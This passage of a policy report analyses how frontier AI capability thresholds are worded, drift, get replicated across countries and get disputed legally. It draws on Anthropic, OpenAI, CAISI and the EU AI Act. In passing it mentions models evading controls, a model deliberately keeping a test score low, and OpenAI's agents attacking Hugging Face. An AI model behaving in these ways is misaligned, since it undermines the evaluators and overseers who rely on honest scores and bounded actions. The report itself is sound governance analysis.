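On 26 May, Anthropic changed both parts. The model now had to replace the scarce experts who are the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-resourced team could do the whole job without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic also lowered the required damage to a level comparable with COVID-19.

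Two weeks later, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed this threshold, which it calls CB-2. "Significantly uplift" seems to mean the same as "significantly help" in the February wording, so Mythos 5 would probably have met the first part of the old threshold. Whether it would have met the second part depends on how destructive the resulting weapons could be. The old wording might therefore have led to a different finding on the same evidence.

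### When last year's models become the baseline

A threshold can also lose its force through baseline drift, even if its wording about novices or weapons stays the same. Uplift is measured against what people could do without the model. If that baseline comes to include last year's model, each new release may add only a little uplift while the total danger keeps growing.

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some harmful task and 16 succeed without AI. Each year's best model makes success 1.5 times as likely as the previous year's model did. A law applies to any model that at least doubles the success rate.

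| Best model available | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Ratio to the year before | Ratio to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | – |
| 2024 | 24 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 36 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2026 | 54 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 2027 | 81 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

The law covers every new model from 2025 onwards if the baseline is fixed at no AI, but it never applies if the baseline is last year's model, even though five times as many people succeed by 2027. Companies could make the increase from one model to the next even smaller by releasing models more often. At the same overall pace, four releases a year would each raise the success rate by only about 11%.

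Measuring the difference instead of the ratio would reduce the problem but not remove it. If the law applied at 20 extra successes per 1,000 attempts, it would again cover the 2025 model under the fixed baseline, but under the moving baseline it would cover no model until 2027, when the yearly gain reaches 27.

Competition produces the same effect within a single year. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in 2025, and either model alone would raise successes from 16 to 36. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because attackers would use the other one. But there are still 20 more successes than there would be with neither model.

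A moving baseline is useful for estimating how much harm a regulator would prevent by stopping a particular release. If an equally capable model is already free to download, nobody can recall it, and blocking another may achieve little. Reflection made this kind of comparison when it measured its Beam model against Kimi K3. The argument for a moving baseline is weaker when the older model is available only through a company's servers, because that company can still add safeguards or withdraw it. A regulator could therefore limit the baseline to models that people can already download, but the baseline would still rise each time someone released a stronger one.

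Companies have chosen a variety of baselines, and some are much more exposed to drift than others.

| Text | Baseline | Can recent models enter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general misuse, 2023 | Search engines and textbooks | No |
| Anthropic, novices, March 2025 | Online resources of 2023 | No |
| Anthropic, novices, July 2026 | None stated | Unclear |
| Anthropic, expert teams, July 2026 | The best AI models of 2023 | No |
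| OpenAI, biological weapons, 2025 | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| OpenAI, "High" cyber level, 2025 | "Existing bottlenecks" | Possibly |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks, 2025 | No generative AI | No |
| METR's template, protection against theft | Models that anyone can download | Yes |

Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's cyber levels as having no stated comparison, but the word "existing" could be read as one. If GPT-5.3-Codex had already removed the bottlenecks of 2025, someone might argue that its successor removed no existing bottlenecks. OpenAI's examples make this reading less likely, because a model that automates complete attacks seems to qualify regardless of what earlier models could do.

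METR's template deliberately lets its threshold drift. It requires strong protection against theft for models "not inferior" to at least one that anyone can download. This is apparently meant to exempt models that a downloadable one has overtaken, since thieves would gain little by stealing them. Read literally, though, the clause would cover almost every model, because nearly any model is at least as good as some weak downloadable one.

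The wording of an outcome threshold can create the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes thresholds based on an intolerable outcome and the scenarios that could lead to it. The assessments test whether a model could "uniquely" enable such a scenario. Once two companies have models that could enable it, neither model does so uniquely, even though the scenario has become more likely.

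Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the baseline to change if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But it excluded other companies' language models from the baseline. Anthropic argued that the danger from those models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous too. SB 53 also excludes foundation models from its baseline, but once somebody posts a model's answer on an ordinary website, that website arguably counts towards the baseline.

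Fixed baselines are also hard to recreate. An evaluator in 2026 can't give volunteers the internet of 2023, because websites have changed and search engines now answer questions with AI. Anthropic acknowledged that its comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice and said it had included the comparison to clarify the concept. The newer comparison is with the best AI models of 2023, which somebody would need to have kept running.

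Anthropic has made much larger changes to what happens when a model crosses a threshold. In 2025, a footnote in its policy already allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer's model posed a serious risk, because its own model would then add little to that risk. Version 3.4 of the policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what competitors do, from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. In 2025, Anthropic expected the threshold for expert teams to require a new level of safeguards, ASL-4. It now plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider set of uses, and most of the stronger security measures are among the industry recommendations.

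So an Anthropic model can cross the threshold for expert teams regardless of rivals' models, but those models can reduce what Anthropic does afterwards. As checks on this, the policy requires the company to report the total risk from its models even when their added risk is small. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework also takes account of other developers through marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what is already there.

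### Who is a novice, and how much help is significant?

"Undergraduate STEM degrees" covers both a physicist and a microbiologist. Suppose a model makes the physicist 1.2 times as likely to succeed at a biological task and the microbiologist 2.5 times as likely. If "significantly" means at least doubling the chance of success, the model crosses the threshold only if the volunteer is the microbiologist.

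An appendix to Anthropic's 2025 policy narrowed the range by specifying attackers with funding, up to a year to work and no specialised expertise at the start, which seems to exclude the microbiologist. The July 2026 table omits these details, so an evaluator working only from the table has less guidance than one had in 2025.

The 2025 policy also worded its threshold inconsistently. Its summary referred to help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while the full definition referred to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. A model that greatly helped someone obtain a pathogen but gave no help with releasing it would meet the full definition but arguably not the summary. The 2026 versions keep the summary's "and". If evaluators had relied on the full definition before, the threshold became harder to cross even though "novice" and "significantly" did not change.

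Anthropic said in 2025 that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a list of capabilities that would lead it to adopt stronger safeguards. It treated the list as sensitive but planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Secrecy is reasonable because a public list could help attackers decide what to ask a model for. But the company could also shorten or lengthen the list without changing the public wording, and most outsiders would not know.

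Courts make vague legal standards more exact as they decide cases, but companies' frameworks have no equivalent process. Anthropic's finding about one model may influence how it judges the next, but the company doesn't have to interpret the threshold the same way both times, and it can rewrite the threshold between the two decisions.

A company could instead attach a number to its description. METR's template does this for models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks at no more than the cost of human experts. A model meets the description if it has a 50% chance of solving problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. This leaves evaluators much less to interpret, but it makes the threshold depend on a set of test problems, which can become outdated in the same ways as any other benchmark.

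### Why some wording has lasted

The Frontier Model Forum argues that outcome thresholds can rest on "durable scenarios", and Anthropic's record gives this some support, since the company has generally changed or removed the more exact parts of its policy first. Under its 2023 policy, a model met the threshold for autonomous replication (the ability to copy itself and survive without human help) if it could complete half of the listed tasks. Anthropic replaced some of the tasks within a year, and in October 2024 it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. It also removed a rule that its tests should leave room for a sixfold increase in effective computing power, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

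At the same time, Anthropic stopped naming tests in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. The new checkpoint, based on software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours, was absent from the 2026 versions. The phrase about people with basic technical backgrounds outlasted both the named tests and the checkpoint, and the company acted on it in 2025 by adding safeguards it would otherwise not have needed. This is fairly good evidence that a description can remain in use after its tests are dropped and still constrain the company that wrote it.

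The other explanation is that descriptions last because whoever wrote them can reinterpret or replace them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic removed the threshold for entry-level researchers soon after saying it was hard to rule out that a model had crossed it, and changed the threshold for expert teams shortly before a finding that depended on it. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic made either change to avoid a result. A complete rewrite of the policy must have been under way for more than two weeks, and the company said the change for expert teams would track the threat better. Part of that change also made the threshold easier to cross, since the weapons no longer had to be far worse than COVID-19.

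Clarifying a threshold can narrow it, as a change in July 2026 shows. Suppose AI capabilities normally improve by 10 points a year. Progress from human research and new hardware then slows to 5 points, but AI tools double that, returning the total to 10. Anthropic says this would not count as dramatic acceleration, because the overall rate has not risen and may not rise later. This is reasonable if the danger comes from progress speeding up out of control. But AI would account for half of all progress, and some readers of the earlier wording might have expected that to meet the threshold.

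Anthropic publishes its changes with a changelog and, for most updates, a marked-up copy of the text. Outsiders can therefore see that a threshold has moved, which they couldn't do if the company only changed its private understanding of "significantly". But they usually can't tell whether the old wording would have given a different result for the next model, because the company reports its finding only under the new wording.

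The two explanations fit different parts of the wording. The descriptions of harm have been fairly stable, and it is still easy to say why a novice with a biological weapon would be dangerous. The wording on how much help is too much has changed more, and companies need that wording when their tests no longer give a clear answer. A law that adopted a company's threshold could copy the text as of a certain date, so that later edits had no legal effect. It could also require developers to judge the first model after any change under both the old and new wording.

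## Can another country check the result?

Judging a model under both the old and new wording would help outsiders follow a company's findings, but they would still have to trust the underlying tests. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify that a model has crossed a threshold. Verification is especially hard for foreign governments, which usually can't order the developer to hand over a model or its test records. Yet a model released in one country can reach users in most others within a day. A government that restricts its own companies will also want to know whether foreign models above the same threshold face similar duties.

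### What a second evaluator needs

To repeat a benchmark run, an evaluator needs the same model, either as a file or through the developer's servers. Models with the same name may differ, because developers often run a compressed copy that stores the model's numbers less precisely, and they can update a hosted model without renaming it. The evaluator also needs the questions and answers, the harness, the elicitation settings and the computing budget, and would need much more to check a real-world finding.

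| What the evaluator needs | To repeat a benchmark score | To repeat an uplift finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, with the same safeguards on or off | The same, available for the whole trial |
| Task | The questions and the answer key | A safe substitute for the dangerous task, and the reasons for choosing it |
| Set-up | Harness, prompts, number of attempts and computing budget | The training, time and tools that participants receive |
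| People | None, unless people grade the answers | Novices or experts with similar backgrounds |
| Place | Suitable computers | Often a specialist laboratory with safety approval |
| Baseline | None, or a reference model | The same internet, books and older models |
| Secret information | The questions, if they are private | What attackers can already do and where they fail |
| Usual time | Days | Months |

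### Three institutes, one model

In October and November 2024, the US, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise. Conditions were nearly ideal because the model was open-weight, so anyone could download it, the questions were public, and the three teams were partners who met every week.

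Their results still differed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore measured 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to how the software picked out the final answer and how much text the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If the legal threshold had been 95%, the correction would have moved Singapore's score from below it to above it, while the UK's score would have stayed just below.

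On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving its prompt and got 82.7. No team made a mistake, but a law with a threshold of 80 would have covered the model only under the US result.

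The institutes could resolve the first disagreement because they showed each other their code and records. If rival governments refused to share theirs, neither could tell a software error from a deliberate attempt to change the result.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the network's second exercise, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks, and covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyberattack tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*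 (2025). Neither exercise's list of participants includes the United States or China.

Agent tests are harder to repeat because more of the set-up can vary. Some of the original tests used a language model to imitate the tools, so the same action could produce a different response each time. The organisers replaced these imitations with fixed tools written by hand. Then they had to translate the tasks from English into eight languages and decide which parts of the tools' code to translate.

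Results also varied with the grader. Human annotators and two AI models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and the organisers counted how often these graders disagreed. A score trigger for agents would therefore have to specify the grader as well as the test.

Seah and colleagues say their main aim was to understand the testing methods, and they identify the models in the fraud and leakage tests only by letter. Withholding the names is sensible for an exercise about methods, but it prevents another government from comparing its own results for the same models. None of the three exercises tried to establish whether a model had crossed a regulatory threshold.

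### How far the set-up can move a score

The largest recent difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation gave Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on another that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

The foundation considers the lower score the right one for comparing companies. A law about what a capable user could do with the model might reasonably use the higher one. If a treaty set its threshold at "90% on ARC-AGI-3" without naming a harness, two governments could reach opposite findings in good faith.

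Much smaller differences matter when a model is close to the threshold. A difference of five percentage points on GPQA-diamond changes the Joint Research Centre score by 0.16, about three times the distance between Mistral Large's score and the threshold.

Gaps of this size are common. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the American safety institute, tested a Chinese model using a short prompt from the developer that told the model how to format its answers (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Without the prompt, the model's scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower.

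Even the same institute can publish different numbers for the same model. CAISI's report of 8 July 2026 gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9. A joint British and American report two weeks later gives it 24%. A change in the set-up might explain the difference, but the later report does not say whether there was one. CAISI also warns that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it uses different instructions, software and computing budgets.

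Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing a reference model with the same set-up. If a tight budget lowers every model's score by a similar amount, two institutes may still agree about which model is stronger even when their scores differ. This works less well when the harness suits one company's models better than another's, as a harness with OpenAI's own features might.

### American tests of Chinese models

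CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published the most extensive series of cross-border tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the first, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. CAISI then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. In 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and it tested Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

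| Published | Model | Main finding on capability |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The strongest Chinese model at its release, but behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on software and cyber tasks for agents |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading US models |
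| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76% for leading US models |

Two parties can agree about a score and still disagree about what a model can do, as happened with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's results put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Yet CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-diamond, where V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%.

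The disagreement came mainly from the choice of tests. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI chose all its tests before seeing the results, which is a good answer to the charge that it picked the ones that made DeepSeek look weak. Keeping test questions private, as CAISI does with PortBench, makes it harder to cheat with leaked questions, but it also prevents DeepSeek from rerunning the test to check the result.

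CAISI uses a method from school examinations to combine the results of its tests. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, which means Opus 4.6 has about three times the odds of solving a given task.

The combined result depends partly on how much each subject counts. CAISI gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, so an institute that gave mathematics more weight would have found a smaller gap. A government could defend either set of weights, so there is good reason to agree on the weights before testing.

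The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. The article adds that CAISI probably has its own political agenda.

The first evaluation gave critics some grounds for that suspicion. In the NIST announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His remarks would make it hard for Beijing to accept CAISI as neutral, though they don't make the scores wrong. The later reports are more restrained. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI sets out Z.ai's claims next to its own results and calls the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

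Neither the Chinese developers nor their government seems to have published a detailed reply to the test results. Chinese ministries did respond in September 2026 to a separate American accusation that Chinese companies were using distillation, which means extracting abilities from US models by collecting their answers. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused the US of "anxiety and double standards". The statements it quotes do not mention CAISI's scores.

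China also tests its own models, but its published results are hard to use as a check on CAISI's. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a 2025 study in which CAICT, a Chinese research academy, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and rated nine of them medium risk. But CAICT doesn't name the models behind most of its reported results, so a foreign institute generally can't test the same model and compare.

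### What open weights change

Open weights remove the biggest obstacle to repeating a test, which is access to the model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so the developer, Z.ai, could neither see the questions nor change the model during the tests. To check for errors in its set-up, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat the tests that use public questions and keep a copy of the model in case somebody disputes the finding years later.

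The Kimi K3 test shows how not having a model's weights limits an evaluator. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published their results on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot AI planned to release the weights. The way the model was available at the time limited which tests they could run, so they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks. That estimate was less certain than their estimates for other models.

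The leading American models are closed, so it is much harder for China to check results on them than for the United States to check results on Chinese models. CAISI tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview with some safeguards switched off, which gave it a better view of their full abilities. A Chinese institute would normally have to use the public versions, where refusals could lower the scores. Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the joint report on Kimi K3 also doesn't identify the American models in its main comparison, so outsiders can test Kimi K3 but can't repeat the comparison exactly.

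Even with the same weights and software, two institutes can reach different findings by chance. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, just enough to put it over the lowest cyber floor that Anterola and colleagues propose. If the model's true success rate is 10%, a second institute making ten attempts would have a 35% chance of seeing it fail every time and finding it below the floor.

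Open weights also have a drawback for regulators. If foreign institutes can't fully check a model until its weights are public, any finding that it is dangerous comes too late to recall it. Users who run the model themselves can also remove its safeguards.

### Repeating a real-world finding

A second country would find it much harder to repeat a laboratory trial such as Hong's. It would have to recruit novices with similar training, but biology courses in one country may include more laboratory work than those in another. The baseline would also differ, because people would search the web in another language and find different videos and instructions. These differences could change the result even if both trials used the same model.

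Two countries can also get different results by chance. Suppose a model doubles a success rate, and each country runs a trial large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. There is a 64% chance that both trials will detect it and a 32% chance that only one will, so the two governments would disagree about a third of the time even if both ran their trials correctly. They could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to combine their data.

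The information behind a real-world finding may be secret as well. An intelligence agency might know that a group tried to make a weapon and failed at a particular step. If a new model helps with that step, the agency has good evidence of danger. But publishing the evidence could expose an informant and show other groups which problem to solve. If the agency withholds it, a foreign government would receive the conclusion without the facts it needs to judge it.

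Allies can share some of this information, and British and American evaluators already run cyber tests together. Rival governments have more reason to hold back, since evidence about how a model might break into a power grid could help the other side attack one. Score triggers can have the same problem, as with the classified American benchmarks for cyber capabilities.

Two governments could instead agree to test with the same unclassified task, such as growing a harmless virus, and each keep secret its reasons for accepting it. But the task would only be a proxy for making a weapon, and neither government could check whether the other had good reasons to think the two were similar.

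Another partial answer, which Brundage and colleagues suggest, is for independent auditors to inspect a company's sensitive material under strict confidentiality and publish only their conclusions. They describe four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and they can rule out significant deception only at the highest. The top two levels aren't feasible yet.

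Such an audit would help a foreign government only if it trusted the auditor, and rival governments might have trouble agreeing on one. The audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

### Attested evaluation

Attested evaluation could let governments check a score without seeing the model or running the test themselves. It uses secure hardware or a cryptographic proof to show that a particular model produced a particular result. With secure hardware, the process might work like this:

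1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the test software. They calculate its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The developer records a fingerprint of the model in the same way, without revealing the model itself.
3. The developer loads the encrypted model into a protected part of a computer, and the evaluator loads the encrypted questions. Neither can read the other's material.
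4. The computer runs the test and produces a statement containing the fingerprints and the score. It signs the statement with a secret key protected by the hardware.
5. The other government checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expected.

This would help with a test like PortBench. DeepSeek could have a closed model tested without giving CAISI a copy, and CAISI could keep its questions private. DeepSeek could confirm that the score was real but couldn't judge whether the questions were fair.

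Both sides would have to trust the hardware. The Chinese government might distrust a chip made by an American company, much as Cold War governments disagreed about how to measure nuclear explosions. Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken the protections on some commercial chips, and a developer that runs its own data centre has that access.

A cryptographic proof avoids the need to trust a chip. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model, then produces a mathematical proof that this model gave these answers to these questions. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. But producing one takes far more computing power than running the model normally, so for now the method suits small models and short tests much better than a leading model working for hours with tools.

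Neither method shows that the developer released the model it tested. A regulator would have to compare the tested model's fingerprint with that of the model on the company's servers, and repeat the check after each update. A compressed copy would have a different fingerprint. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to users. An attested score for the full version would not strictly apply to the compressed one.

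A developer could also run the test several times and submit only the lowest score. If random error is typically 2.5 percentage points, the lowest of ten scores will average almost four points below the model's true level. The regulator could prevent this by requiring a record of every run or by choosing the questions at the last moment.

Attestation doesn't show whether the test was a good one. Both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores could carry a valid signature, and the law would still have to specify which harness counts. A signature would also be valid if the model or its developer deliberately kept the score low. For a real-world threshold, attestation could confirm which model the volunteers used, but not that they were novices or that the task resembled making a weapon.

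### What governments have agreed

No international text from 2026 appears to use either kind of trigger. The closest binding example is still the AI Act, which applies across EU member states.

The United States and China took a first step in September 2026. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. As reported, neither the channel nor the dialogue includes a capability threshold or a benchmark score. An incident channel doesn't need either, because governments can use it after something has gone wrong without first agreeing on what the model could do.

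*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building an international agency out of the existing network of institutes. The agency would start with joint evaluations and later check whether countries follow agreed safeguards. Countries would have a reason to join because their access to advanced chips would depend on membership. Outside evaluators would need controlled access to each model, and perhaps its weights. An agency with that access could spare governments from relying on a rival's institute, but it would still need common tests and a way to handle secret threat information.

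A much simpler first step would be for American and Chinese institutes to repeat the 2024 exercise. They could each test the same open-weight model on public questions, then exchange code and records. This would require no secret information, and it would show whether the two sides can agree on a score before either asks the other to act on one.

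## How can a finding be disputed?

Even if two institutes agree on a score, a developer or its government can still reject the finding. It might argue that the evaluators ran the test badly. It might accept the score but dispute what the rule's wording means. Or it might accept both the score and the reading of the rule, but argue that the test doesn't fit the rule's purpose because this particular model isn't dangerous. A driver caught speeding could similarly argue that the radar gun was faulty, that the private lane was not a "road", or that the limit was meant to protect schoolchildren and none were around at midnight.

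| Dispute over | Under a score trigger | Under a real-world threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Likely near the line, but another run of the test often settles it | Likely, and another trial can take months |
| Meaning | Rare if the rule names the test version, the harness and the score | Very likely, over words such as "novice" and "meaningful" |
| Fit with the purpose | Likely, especially as the test ages | Less likely, because the threshold describes the harm itself |

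Drafters can change what a developer disputes, but they can't easily prevent disputes. Naming a test and a score settles most questions of meaning in advance, so a developer whose model scores well above the threshold can dispute little except the choice of test. A real-world capability threshold names no test to dispute, but the regulator usually has to rely on proxy tests to apply it, and the developer can then dispute those.

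### The European procedure

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out how the AI Act handles disputes over a finding. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model has high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will have them. The second date can come before training ends because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out, providers plan large training runs and set aside the computing power in advance.

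When a provider notifies the Commission that its model meets the requirement, it may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This disputes whether the requirement fits the model, while accepting that the model meets it. The provider has the burden of proof, so if its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the regulated class.

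The argument is hard to win because the law, as the European Commission explains it, already associates systemic risk with the most advanced models. A provider might say that only a few hundred hospital staff use its model and that nobody can download it. That would help show that the model's reach is limited, but the Commission could answer that the provider might open access next month.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. It then has to justify its decision, so which side must make the case depends partly on how the process began.

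A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal. It must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A company could use this route if newer models had overtaken its own, but not to argue that the Commission had misread a benchmark. The route covers only models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. If a provider notified the Commission of its model and the Commission rejected its arguments, Article 52 gives it no equivalent right.

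A company that thinks the original decision was mistaken can challenge it in the EU's General Court. Under the EU treaties, it normally has two months to ask the court to annul a decision addressed to it. A company that waits six months for the first reassessment will miss that deadline and lose its chance to challenge the original decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. On complex technical questions, EU judges usually check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion, rather than redo the assessment. A company would therefore do better to show that the Commission used the wrong answer key than to argue that another benchmark was more informative.

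To bring such a challenge, a provider needs to see the evidence against it. The Commission has drafted rules on access to its files in enforcement cases about AI systems, meaning the products built on models. These rules do not cover the classification of models under Article 52. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* supports the draft's safeguards but asks for more protection for outsiders who supply information.

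### A sentence in OpenAI's framework

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a disagreement about a framework's wording can become a legal dispute. One such dispute began within days of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

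Both sides accepted that OpenAI was treating the model as High for cyber risk, but they disagreed about which safeguards that required. OpenAI lists the safeguards for each level in one column of a table. For High cyber capability, the list includes safeguards against misalignment (the risk that a model acts on goals of its own) before "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. But the column beside it, which describes the risk, mentions models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

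OpenAI read the two columns together, so that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) called the company's wording "ambiguous", and OpenAI promised there to clarify its intended meaning. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

The critics' reading of the table seems better. The other safeguards in the same column apply to every High model, and a reader would expect an exception to appear next to the duty it limits. A second table gives OpenAI some support. It lists a safeguards report on misalignment as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, which suggests the drafters connected the two ideas. But OpenAI published its interpretation in the same document that announced the model's High rating, and it would have been more convincing if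 published earlier.

OpenAI's reading also depends on measuring whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

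The system card has evidence for both sides. CAISI saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks for tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Making progress for hours doesn't meet OpenAI's definition unless the model could complete enough of an attack to cause the harm.

OpenAI treated its doubts about the two abilities in opposite ways. It rated the model High for cyber risk because it could not rule that level out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because the model "did not demonstrate" it. If it had treated autonomy the way it treated cyber risk, the extra safeguards would probably have been necessary even on its own reading of the framework. OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on those risks. The main facts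 were therefore largely agreed, and whether OpenAI broke its framework depended on the meaning of one phrase and on who had to prove what.

The Midas Project could complain but not sue. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public outcome seems to have followed.

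If a case reached a judge, it is unclear who would benefit from the ambiguity. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would count against OpenAI. But they are reluctant to punish someone under a rule that gave no fair warning. Ruling for OpenAI on that ground would reward vague drafting, because a less exact framework would be harder to break.

Another argument over wording followed in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the internal model looked "awfully like" it met OpenAI's Critical level for cyber risk, and the Midas Project's founder agreed on "a plain reading". The stakes were higher this time because the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Further testing of the model could not settle whether Hugging Face counted as one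 of the "hardened targets" in the definition. Still, the attack gave outsiders evidence they could use without access to the model, and that evidence would not have counted under a trigger based on benchmark scores.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, and no court had ruled on either. The reported claims concern unsafe testing, unauthorised access and misleading statements, so the case may well end without a decision on what OpenAI's thresholds mean.

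### When a federal agency writes the threshold

SB 53 lets companies write their own thresholds. If Congress had a federal agency write them instead, a company that disagreed with the agency could sue, and the court's approach would depend on what the dispute was about.

*Loper Bright* ended the Chevron doctrine, under which federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court held that the doctrine conflicted with the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to decide questions of law themselves. Judges now adopt an agency's reading only if they find it persuasive.

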